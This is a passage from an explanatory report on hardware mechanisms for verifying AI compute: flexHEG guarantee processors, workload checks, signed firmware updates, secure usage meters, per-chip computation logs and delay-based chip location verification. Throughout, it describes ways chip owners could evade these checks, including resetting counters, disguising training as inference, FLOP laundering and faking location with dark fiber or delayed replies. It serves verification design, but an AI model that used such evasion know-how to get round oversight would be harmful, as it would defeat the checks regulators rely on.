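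The other solution is for the NIC to read the GPUs' memory, but those readings pass through several components that a sophisticated owner might alter. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential mode also blocked outside devices from reading GPU memory, so Nvidia would have had to make changes before it could be combined with this form of flexHEG. Large cloud companies have built their own networking hardware and protocols, and replacing them with a flexHEG version would probably be expensive.

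### Four ways to check a workload

Once the data has been observed, somebody still has to turn it into a claim such as "this run did not use reinforcement learning". Petrie and Aarne compare four methods for doing this, which put very different burdens on the developer.

The simplest approach is to keep detailed logs for human auditors. The device takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores their fingerprints. At the audit, the developer hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that led from one to the next. This needs little new technology, but it has the same drawbacks as auditing attested logs: the developer exposes its methods, and the auditors need a lot of time. To reduce the exposure, the developer could keep the logs unless an incident occurs, as with an aircraft's flight recorder, or regulators could receive them after a delay.

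Automated scanning of unmodified workloads requires the least from developers. The guarantee processor uses clock cycles, power use, memory use and communication patterns to classify a job as compliant or not. It will sometimes be wrong, and a developer whose legitimate job triggers an alarm may have to clear itself by revealing the job or constructing a harmless example that triggers the same alarm. An owner who doesn't mind detection can keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes. Keeping the scanner's workings secret would help, but they are hard to hide from a state, and secrecy defeats the purpose of an open design. An owner who wants to cheat undetected also risks being caught later, because regulators could run improved scanners on old logs.

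In the third method, the developer declares the *compute graph*, a list of the mathematical operations and data transfers that make up the job. If the developer declares everything in advance, the device can check the job before it starts. This doesn't work for models whose path depends on the data, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens to different parts of the network. For these, the software has to declare each operation as it happens.

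The guarantee processor can test the declarations by repeating a random sample of the operations and comparing the results. Even a small sample is effective against large-scale cheating. If an owner falsified 1% of operations and the processor rechecked 500 at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. This assumes that the owner cannot predict the sample or feed the processor false memory readings. Petrie and Aarne list the problem of false memory readings as an open question.

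The size of the graph is another difficulty. Petrie and Aarne guess that each accelerator would generate about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then add one gigabyte to the graph every second, which is too much for each device to store, so the devices would have to divide the analysis among themselves. The developer would also have to adapt its software to make the declarations and give up some ways of overlapping operations that the device cannot track.

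The last method is to let developers use the hardware only through an approved software framework. The framework can leave out the functions needed for forbidden work, or require developers to state a model's size before training starts. This method produces few false alarms, and checking is relatively easy. But developers have to work within the framework's limits, which could seriously burden researchers trying out new methods. Adapting a popular framework such as PyTorch would make the change easier, but it would risk inheriting flaws from code not written with security in mind.

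Petrie and Aarne recommend focusing ambitious research on declarations made during the run, because these reveal less than manual audits, are harder to fool than scanning and restrict developers less than a framework. They estimate that the description language and checking system would take about 20 person-years, and expect the other methods to be ready sooner.

### Changing the rules

A guarantee processor would install new firmware only if at least *k* of *n* listed parties had signed it. It would compute the firmware's fingerprint, check the accompanying signatures, and ignore duplicates and any from unlisted signers. Under a five-of-seven rule, for example, an attacker would have to steal five keys to force an update through, and legitimate updates could continue after two keys were lost.

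The thresholds can vary with the type of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a number within an agreed range. An update can also change the list of signers, which Dalrymple values because a scheme that begins with one government could become multilateral without new hardware. The mechanism does not determine who should be on the list, which is a political question.

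The owner still has to install the update. If the device only provides evidence, installation can be voluntary, because each signed statement identifies the rules the device applied. If the device enforces the rules, owners need some pressure to install updates. Offline licensing could supply it if each license stated the oldest acceptable version of the rules and the device refused to run with an older one. With a three-month license, an owner could ignore new rules for up to three months, but shorter licenses would mean more work for operators. Machines without an internet connection could receive licenses through a data diode, a link that physically allows data in but not out. Dalrymple wants to be able to update the rules as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

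Mandatory updates expose owners to ever stricter rules. As a safeguard, owners could always have the right to return a device to a permanent baseline, such as one that only limits cluster size. But nobody could fix a security flaw found in the baseline without the owners' cooperation.

### Design goals and the price of mediation

Petrie and Aarne turn all this into 25 requirements, several of which matter for the comparison with confidential computing. Outsiders must be able to confirm that the system works as claimed and has no backdoors. The system should fit existing racks and cooling systems, work with different makes of accelerator, rarely raise false alarms, and change little about how developers work. They also want it to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027.

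Of the requirements, cost conflicts most directly with the interlock. If encryption adds the same percentage to a system's cost as it uses of the system's computing power, encrypting traffic at the NIC would fit within Petrie and Aarne's ordinary cost tolerance of 1–2%. Encrypting NVLink would fit only within the 5% tolerance for regulated settings, and encrypting all memory traffic only within the 20% tolerance for high-level backing. The enclosure and the guarantee processor would add to these costs.

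An interlock also has to keep up with each new generation of accelerators, whereas a device that only takes measurements from outside the data path needs replacing less often. To address this, Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the guarantee processor out of the high-speed data path where possible. Ordinary network hardware could encrypt and forward the data while the guarantee processor controls the keys and reads samples from a buffer.

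If even that adds too much overhead, the devices could authenticate only some of the traffic. Two devices share a secret that determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication tag, and the rest carry a dummy. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine tags. This would probably catch an owner who altered many blocks, but probably not one who altered a single block. Anyone tapping the line could also read the data. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this approach makes the system's security much harder to reason about.

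### Prototypes

The August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, set the end of 2025 as the target for compelling prototypes. It rated the component technologies between 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and aimed for at least 7.

The prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe as existing in April 2025 measures power. Its guarantee processor is an added component that takes high-resolution power readings from outside the accelerator. Power use is hard to falsify without modifying the hardware and may help to identify the type of workload, so such a device could be used to check other records. The prototype supports the idea that outsiders can attach a measuring device without redesigning the chip. It does not test the interlock, because a power meter cannot read data or form an encrypted cluster. Petrie and Aarne give no figures for how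 well it recognised workloads.

The interim report by Petrie and colleagues mentions work on a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software. Each unit was expected to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. The team presented the device as a starting point for other researchers, said it would not meet all the security requirements, and reported no test results. It may or may not be the same device as the power-measurement prototype.

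In April 2025 the auditable processor, the compute-graph system and the automated checks were still proposals. The estimates for building these and a tamper-evident enclosure add up to at least 50 person-years, not counting the work of combining them into a working system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major effort by outsiders would need a budget of $10–100 million. The reports' case for feasibility therefore rests mainly on existing parts built for other purposes, such as network cards with built-in encryption and small security processors.

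### A single point of failure

If a guarantee processor sits on an accelerator's only data path, its failure can stop the accelerator. Large training runs are already fragile. Meta's Llama 3 run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Any bug or backdoor in a standard guarantee processor would also affect every accelerator that used it.

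In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues propose using three processors from different manufacturers to guard against one being faulty or compromised. The processors would run the same checks and decide by a two-thirds vote, so the other two could outvote a bad one. Petrie and colleagues concede that adding suppliers may also give a saboteur more chances to interfere with the chip. Voting would not help against a mistake in the rules or the firmware, since all three processors would share it. The interim report lists faulty updates and stolen or deleted signing keys among the problems that need more research.

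A related fear is that a hostile government could use the self-destruct mechanism to disable another country's chips. To prevent this, the overview by Petrie and colleagues proposes keeping tamper detection and response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger self-destruction remotely. A government with enough signing keys could still stop the chips by withholding licenses, if the devices require them.

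### Rules that are hard to specify

The guarantee processor can only apply rules expressed in terms of computation. A limit on the number of linked accelerators is easy to write. Petrie and Aarne expect it to take considerably more work to write rules that check for reinforcement learning or whether a developer ran its safety tests properly. Other rules may be impossible to write. For example, the same computation can find a flaw in a computer system whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so the chip cannot distinguish the two uses.

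In the overview, Petrie and colleagues accept this limit and propose combining flexHEG with inspections, whistleblower rewards and intelligence work, which can supply the context that a chip lacks. They also hope researchers will learn which architectures and training methods are dangerous, so that rules can refer to those instead of to "safety" in general. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it means the most reliable flexHEG rules would for some time concern quantities such as computation and cluster size.

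The same difficulty affects the promise that future updates will never turn the device against its owner, which Dalrymple includes in his definition of a flexHEG. To guarantee it, engineers would have to define "backdoor" and "surveillance" in a formal language and enforce those definitions in a layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. The overview he co-wrote says this is most likely infeasible for early devices, and recommends configuring them for verification only, with no forced updates. It also expresses doubt that governments with the power to set the rules would agree to restrict themselves in this way, even if the engineering problem were solved.

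## Measuring usage with existing counters or dedicated meters

Laws already set thresholds based on the amount of computation in a training run, so a chip that measures computation would be useful to a verifier. But a reading from one chip is not enough, because the verifier needs the total for a particular model, excluding any work that did not go into it.

### Estimating a run from the outside

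Consider a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, which is about what an H100 can reach with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The fraction of peak speed that they achieve is called *utilisation*, and here it is 40%. The cluster then performs

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second

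or about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP per day. It passes the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> mark after about 29 days and reaches about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after 90 days. The result is only as good as the figures that go into it:

| Case | Total after 90 days | Days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 |
| Utilisation is 30% | 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 39 |
| Utilisation is 50% | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 23 |
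| 8-bit numbers at twice the speed | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 14 |
| 2,000 chips missing from the records | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 36 |

Errors of this size matter mainly for runs near the threshold. The 90-day run would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP unless its utilisation were below 13%. A 28-day run would use 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 45%, so a developer could make it appear to fall below the threshold by reporting 45% utilisation as 40%.

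The number format can cause a larger error, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. The H100 speed that Petrie and Aarne use in their encryption estimates is for 8-bit integers, and is about double the 16-bit rate. A verifier who assumed 16-bit numbers for an 8-bit run would record about half the true total. The format could also affect which operations count legally. The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, while the revoked US order also counted integer operations, so on a literal reading integer work could have counted under the US order but not toward the EU threshold.

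A rule based on operation counts has to specify whether recomputed operations are included. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. Full recomputation raises the work from the usual six operations per parameter per token to about eight. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the six-operation formula gives 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while a hardware counter would show about 5.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and neither figure is wrong.

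For cloud customers, billing records already supply most of the inputs. Ansari lists chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw among the data providers collect for their own purposes. Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a regulatory threshold. Providers would not need to see customers' code or data. In the example, 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, and would take 2.8 million even at 100%. A provider that flagged every customer above 2.8 million chip-hours would therefore catch every 16-bit run over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on its own machines. It would miss a customer who split the work among several providers, and it would have no records for a developer's own data center.

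In that data center, the biggest source of error may be the developer's account of what the chips were doing. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power for inference and 20% for training, while using the whole facility for one training run. If the owner of the 10,000 chips made this claim, it would declare 6.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute after 90 days, well below the EU threshold. A developer could also describe one long run as a series of unrelated shorter ones. Accurate meters on every chip would not expose either lie, because both lies are about which chips and which weeks belong to the same run.

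### What the counters on today's chips record

Chip designers include performance counters so that programmers can find out why their software is slow. According to Ansari's summary, a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues lists counters on the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic over NVLink and PCIe, and power consumption. These cover most of what a verifier would want to know about a single chip.

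Programmers normally read the counters with a profiling tool, such as Nvidia's Nsight software. The tool starts counting chosen events through the driver and collects the totals after the job runs. Because the hardware can track only some events at a time, a profiler may repeat a short piece of work several times to measure them all. Repeating a three-month training run would be impractical, so a governance tool would have to be limited to a few events and record them continuously.

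To convert the readings into FLOP, software that counts instructions has to multiply the count for each type by the number of operations per instruction. One instruction on a modern GPU can multiply two small blocks of numbers, which takes many operations, and how many depends on the size of the blocks and the number format. An incorrect operation count would bias the total, often by a factor of two. An inspector could test the conversion with a job of known size. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations, and the reading should agree. This would reveal an honest mistake, but an owner who wanted to cheat could run the correct software during the test and change it afterwards.

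O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can directly control and reset performance counters. An owner can stop the counting during part of a run, reset the total, or alter the software that reports it, all without opening the machine. This control is reasonable in a debugging tool, whose only user wants the correct answer.

O'Gara and colleagues use the term *secure meter* for a counter that the user cannot control and that resets only at approved times, such as when a license is renewed. They propose that it count arithmetic operations, instructions, memory transfers, data leaving the chip, and use of the tensor cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic. The chip would sign the readings with its own key, as it does an attestation report. The connection between the meter and the signing component also needs protection, because if someone falsified a reading before it was signed, the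 valid signature would make it look genuine.

Keeping the total when the power goes off is difficult. Flash memory can hold it, but a chip that wrote to flash after every operation would be slow and would soon wear the memory out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at intervals, such as once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a final save if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power just before each save and leave up to an hour of work unrecorded, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per chip in the example. They also mention rounding the total up whenever the chip restarts. If the chip added an hour of full-speed operation each time, the owner would gain nothing by cutting the power.

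### Confidential mode turns the counters off

Nvidia's version of confidential computing turns these counters off. The two would otherwise seem to work well together, because confidential computing provides the signing key and an isolated place to run the program that reads the counters. Nvidia's developer blog post *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* explains that turning them off prevents side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as the pattern of memory accesses. Nertney (2023) gives the same reason in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*. According to an article in ACM Queue, the hardware enforces the restriction.

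Later documents show no sign of a change. Nvidia's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) states that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems in confidential mode, and Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* rule out profiling tools in the eight-GPU Protected PCIe mode. The guide also warns that the standard GPU timing function gives inaccurate results in confidential mode. An auditor's program that estimated utilisation from the time each operation took would therefore need another way to measure that time.

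Nvidia offers programmers a mode called CC-DevTools, in which the counters work. The company's descriptions of its security differ. The blog post describes security protections as disabled in this mode, whereas Nertney writes that encryption stays on and only the paths needed by the developer tools are open. Either way, the developer gives up some protection for its model. The ACM Queue article adds that the attestation report shows when a GPU is in this mode, which a verifier could check.

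A developer might run an agreed sample of its training job in CC-DevTools mode for an hour while the auditor's program measured the utilisation and number format. The developer would then return to full confidential mode, and the auditor would multiply the measured rate by the length of the run. The signed software log described earlier could show that the sample and the main run used the same code. This would work with existing chips, but it assumes the run did not change much after the sample. The counters could also still be reset during the sample.

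A better solution would be for Nvidia to let a program inside the TEE read a coarse total from the counters. Side-channel attacks depend on frequent, detailed readings, so a single monthly total would reveal much less. O'Gara and colleagues envisage such a connection between the counters and the TEE. But if the hardware blocks access to the counters, as the ACM Queue article describes, a firmware update may not restore it on chips already in use.

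Until then, an owner has to choose between readable counters and full confidential mode. In confidential mode, the verifier can use a total calculated from the training log instead of the counters.

### Three designs for a dedicated meter

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter into an AI chip, the cheapest of which is to adapt the existing counters. Kulp and colleagues propose adding logic to compare the readings with a maximum set by a license. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest option against a hostile owner, because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were not designed to resist tampering. A manufacturer could close some of those interfaces, which would make the counters similar to what O'Gara and colleagues call a secure meter.

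Another design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance, which falls as the chip works, and controls logic that the chip needs. When the allowance runs out, that logic stops working until the block receives a new license. The block checks licenses with a circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, reads the public key from permanent memory, and uses a random number generator to prevent reuse of old licenses. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

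There are so many blocks that an owner would gain little by disabling a few, but Ansari notes that they are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single barrier around them. They are also better suited to limiting work than to measuring it. The license issuer knows the maximum work a chip can have done, but not which model the work went into or how much of the allowance the owner used.

The guarantee processor in a flexHEG puts everything in one protected place. Ansari says this design is easier to harden, but that its main problems are the single point of failure and the unknown overhead of passing all the chip's traffic through the processor. Petrie and Aarne's encryption estimates cover part of that overhead.

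A guarantee processor at the chip's edge can monitor the data going in and out, but not the arithmetic in between. To count FLOPs, it would need the accelerator's performance counters, readings of the accelerator's power use, or a copy of the code the accelerator runs. The 2024 flexHEG memo lists performance counters among the possible inputs. If the processor relies on them, its total is only as trustworthy as those counters, so a verifier who distrusts the accelerator's maker still cannot trust the total. Power readings and random rechecks of the arithmetic could help verify it.

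The guarantee processor can establish one figure without help, an upper limit on how much computation a chip has done, which is the chip's peak speed multiplied by the time it was on. For the 10,000 chips in the example, this limit is 2.5 times the true total, so a rule based on it would treat the run as having passed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after less than 12 days instead of 29.

None of the three designs exists as a finished product. Ansari classes on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and cites Barnett and colleagues' judgement that the field lacks working prototypes. The main components are familiar, however. Ansari suggests starting with adapted counters for domestic regulation where providers cooperate, and later using enclosed guarantee processors for international verification.

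### Adding up a run across many chips

Even if each chip has a reliable meter, a verifier cannot just add up the readings, because it has to decide which chips contributed to the model. Petrie and Aarne propose attaching the count to the data. Whenever a chip sends a result to another chip, it also sends a record of all the computation that could have influenced that result. The final weights then come with a record of all the computation that could have influenced them, so the verifier does not have to rely on the developer's account of which chips did what.

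If each accelerator adds the totals it receives to its own count, it can count the same operations more than once. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B, which performs another 1,000. B can correctly report a total of 3,000. But if B sends its result back to A, and A adds B's total to its own 2,000, A gets 5,000, which counts its first 2,000 operations twice. Chips in a training run exchange results continually, so the error would quickly become enormous.

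The solution is to keep a separate entry for each chip:

1. The operator turns every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again. This ensures that no results from earlier work remain.
2. The interlock, the component through which the accelerator's data passes, creates a new session ID and starts a count for it at zero.
3. While the accelerator works, the interlock keeps its own entry up to date. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts its entire log in front, with one entry per chip.
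4. The receiving interlock copies any entries that it does not already have. If it already has an entry for a chip, it keeps the higher of the two numbers and never adds them.
5. When data leaves the cluster, such as the finished weights, the interlock attaches a signed copy of the log. The sum of the entries is the total for that data.

In the example with two chips, A's log now contains 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. If A performs another 500 operations, its own entry rises to 2,500. B's log still shows 2,000 for A until A sends B something new, which is correct because A's latest work cannot yet have influenced anything on B.

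The same mechanism exposes the false claim about inference. The 8,000 chips said to be serving customers appear in the training log if they send results to the 2,000 said to be training, and they would have nothing to send if the claim were true. The log can miss work that a chip never passes on. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning examples for training.

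The logs are small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count. An eight-byte count would overflow in about five hours on a chip working at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A log for the 10,000-chip cluster would therefore take up about 280 kilobytes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log for a million sources would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. In larger networks, some devices could combine the entries of a whole group.

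An accelerator may begin to send a large result before it has finished computing it, so the log at the front of the transmission can be out of date by the time the last of the data leaves. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add a margin to the count in advance, interrupt the transmission if the accelerator exceeds that margin, and hold back any incoming data until the transmission is complete. The margin causes a small overestimate, but the error does not build up, because the receiver compares entries instead of adding them.

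#### Data from outside

The log starts at zero, so a developer could train a model on unmetered chips, or at the end of a previous session, and try to load the weights into the cluster as "data". Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering. To prevent it, the interlock fingerprints everything that enters and logs the fingerprint and the amount of data. An auditor who has examined the same data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, can later confirm that it is ordinary training material.

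Auditors cannot inspect everything, and some data, such as messages from users, arrives while the job is running. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest delaying data as an alternative to inspecting it. The developer would have to show that the data had existed for some time before it entered the cluster, for example by pointing to an earlier record of its fingerprint on a public blockchain. If a rule limited each run to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and imposed a three-month delay, they calculate that a developer who kept restarting from its last saved weights would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to hinder clusters secretly working in parallel, since they need to exchange results constantly. The rules could exempt small amounts of data if the log kept a running total.

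An honest developer also needs to be able to stop and restart its runs. The signed log that accompanies saved weights should make this possible, because the next session can begin with the log's earlier entries instead of treating the weights as unexplained data.

The method depends on the interlock monitoring every exchange. With an interlock on the network card, the simplest approach would be to treat each 72-GPU rack as a single source, which would give the 10,000-chip cluster 139 entries. Attested software could keep similar logs on commercial hardware, since the procedure needs only reliable counts and authenticated messages. Nvidia's counters are off in confidential mode, so the counts would have to come from the logged operations. The owner could also still bypass the software.

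### Recognising training from power and traffic

Metering declared chips does not reveal undeclared training runs. To detect those, a verifier needs some way to recognise training from the outside. Training a large model tends to use many accelerators at a steady, high rate, with regular bursts of communication as they share results. O'Gara and colleagues expect these patterns could distinguish frontier training from other work.

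Ansari cites a result, discussed by Heim and colleagues, in which classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The researchers used datasets such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a university computing cluster. The data covered power consumption and network bandwidth for the whole cluster, and accelerator and memory use for individual machines. This is good evidence that ordinary training leaves a recognisable trace. But the cluster's users had no reason to disguise their jobs, and in Ansari's view the method has not been shown to withstand deliberate evasion.

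Even in the cooperative setting, 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs, of which 200 are large training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each kind. It would find 190 of the training runs and wrongly flag 490 other jobs, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but it would be a serious burden if each one led to an inspection or stopped the job.

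Power readings alone are less informative. Ansari reports that BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, or an average of 150 kilowatts. A regulator can detect such a load without access to the computers, but climate simulations and molecular modelling also run on large machines for weeks. According to Ansari, no published study gives the false-positive rate of power-based training detection, so the method is a poor basis for penalties.

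An owner who wants to avoid detection can mix in irrelevant calculations or divide the job among several data centers or providers, as O'Gara and colleagues describe. Ansari notes that classification becomes less accurate when training is spread across providers. An owner with access to the classifier can also keep adjusting a job until it passes. These methods slow training, but perhaps not enough to deter anyone. If the disguise slowed the example run by 20%, it would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after 36 days instead of 29.

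The best defence is probably to compare several sources of data. An owner who disguises training as inference has to make the power readings, network traffic, memory use and customer records all consistent with inference. Petrie and Aarne also propose running a language model on local, secure hardware to study the code and usage statistics for signs of disguise, so that the developer could be confident its secrets stayed on site. They call for a dataset of compliant and non-compliant jobs to train classifiers, and for red teams to attack those classifiers.

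### Which meter is enough

A domestic regulator hardly needs new hardware to measure usage by companies that rent their chips from a provider. The provider's billing records show which customers could have passed a threshold, and the regulator can ask those customers for detailed figures. Counter readings would help settle cases close to the threshold. The main difficulty is customers who use several providers, because measuring their total usage requires the providers to share records.

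A developer with its own data center can misreport more easily because no outside company keeps records of its usage. A regulator could combine attested training logs with electricity records and an occasional supervised reading of the counters. The developer could falsify any one of these, but falsifying all of them consistently would involve more employees, any of whom could become a whistleblower. Existing features are probably good enough for this purpose, although it would help if Nvidia made a coarse operation count available in confidential mode.

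Exported chips need a secure meter because a foreign owner can reset ordinary counters and may face no inspections. Even then, a lifetime total from each chip would be of limited use. It could disprove an owner's claim that its chips were in storage, but it would not show what the chips had trained or for whom.

In a treaty between rival states, the verifier may trust neither the chips' owner nor their manufacturer, and it has to rule out hidden contributions from chips that supposedly did something else. Only the guarantee processor, with a log that travels with the data, addresses both problems, and it still needs an independent way to check the accelerator's own count. A treaty that took effect before such hardware was ready could fall back on the upper limit on usage, calculated from the number of chips, their hours of operation and their peak speed. Inspectors could check those figures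 with fairly ordinary methods, but the treaty would have to count every switched-on chip as training at full speed.

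## Verifying where a chip is

Locating a chip takes much less information than metering its work. The chip only has to prove its identity to a *landmark server*, a computer at a known location that times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a fast reply must have come from nearby. This method is called delay-based or ping-based location verification.

### From a reply time to a distance

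Brass and Aarne (2024), in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, made the case for using this method on exported AI chips. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank.) A later implementation plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, fills in the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. The server that holds the chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark and presents the chip's certificate.
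2. The landmark sends a fresh random number and starts its clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its attestation key, and the server sends the signed reply back.
4. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.
5. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, since congestion only makes replies slower.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the verifier combines the results.

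The random number rules out prepared replies, as it does in ordinary attestation, and timing everything on the landmark's clock means that nobody has to trust the chip's. If T is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

d ≤ vT / 2

because the signal has to travel both ways. Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second, which gives 1,000 km. The time the chip spends signing also counts as travel time, and each millisecond of it adds 100 km to the fiber figure.

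Nobody can beat the vacuum limit, but it is often too loose to be useful. After experiments with real reply times, Brass and Aarne thought honest chips might fail a test based on this limit more than half the time. The fiber limit is tighter, and an owner could beat it only with something like a radio or laser link.

The paper's worked example shows how the assumed signal speed affects the result. A chip in Tokyo exchanges messages with a landmark in Osaka in 9.33 milliseconds. If the signals travel at fiber speed, the chip is within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. At vacuum speed, the limit is about 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. A chip in Shanghai takes 48.48 milliseconds, which gives a fiber limit of 4,848 km, so the verifier can't rule out China at either speed. A landmark in Tokyo would make it much easier to prove that the Tokyo chip is outside China.

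Internet traffic seldom takes the direct route, so the limits are much larger than the true distances. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. They also found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava. At fiber speed, that gives a limit of 35,600 km, which is too large to rule out any location on Earth.

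### What an owner can and cannot fake

Each landmark's measurement limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If two landmarks are 1,500 km apart and the measurements place the chip within 1,000 km of each, the overlap is 500 km across at its widest and about 1,300 km long. A third landmark would usually shrink this area.

An owner can delay the replies, but this only makes the circles bigger, and the chip's true position stays inside all of them. A computer placed next to the landmark can't answer on the chip's behalf, because it lacks the signing key and has to forward each random number to the distant chip and wait for the reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip times as one-sided evidence, because they can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away. Brass and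 Aarne therefore suggest that if a reply takes longer than a set time, the verifier should treat the chip as possibly being in a restricted country and investigate.

Finding where a chip is, rather than only ruling out places it could be, requires a more precise method. In the implementation plan, landmarks ping each other to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. The maximum distance for each delay is then set so that about 95% of the observations fall below it. According to the plan, researchers have used this method to estimate locations to within about 100 km, with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

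The extra precision makes these methods less secure, because the result depends on how fast connections usually are. An owner could lease *dark fiber*, unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, and make a chip appear closer than it is. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave, to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost $7,800–117,000 a month. Some methods also treat a longer delay as a greater distance, so an owner can shift the estimate by slowing its replies to selected landmarks. In a 2010 experiment that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. They also cite a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the result by about 700 km.

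Export control mainly requires showing that a chip is not in a restricted country, which is simpler than finding its exact location. Hard limits on the chip's distance from a landmark, calculated from its reply time, can show this almost anywhere except near a border. To show that a chip in Gdansk is not in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the signed reply within about one millisecond, even assuming that signals travel no faster than light does in fiber. The landmark would need a very direct connection to the data center, and the chip would have to sign quickly.

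GPS could also locate a chip to within a few metres, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data center, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. The implementation plan suggests authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites as a supplement near borders, although owners would have to install antennas.

### The repurposed version

Recent AI chips already contain a signing key, so a manufacturer could add location checks through software and firmware. Most GPUs can't run the network protocol themselves, so the CPU in the same server runs it for them. According to the implementation plan, the CPU must only relay messages that the GPU has signed. If the CPU could sign replies, the landmarks would locate the CPU instead of the GPU, which could be anywhere.

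Brass and Aarne thought that at most several dozen landmark servers would be enough to check that chips were outside restricted countries, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They very tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500–3,000 to install and $2,000–6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 36 servers would cost $270,000–810,000 over three years.

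Later estimates are higher. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts firmware development at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5–12.5 million a year. The landmark figure matches an IAPS estimate of 100–500 landmarks at roughly $25,000 each per year, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The increase comes from more landmarks and a higher price for each. Even at the top of the range, a system covering a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip per year, which is trivial for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

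The method has worked on an H100 in what Avellar and Grunewald call a rudimentary prototype. According to Transformer, the demonstration used Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier could rent landmark servers instead of building its own network. Neither account includes a measured error.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* does report measurements for two other Nvidia GPUs. Using 167 landmarks from the public RIPE network, the test placed a rented V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 false sites tried. It placed a newer B200 within 44 km. Either result would usually be enough to identify the country. However, the hosts were cooperative, and according to the paper, a host could cut the power, refuse to run the test or avoid the landmarks.

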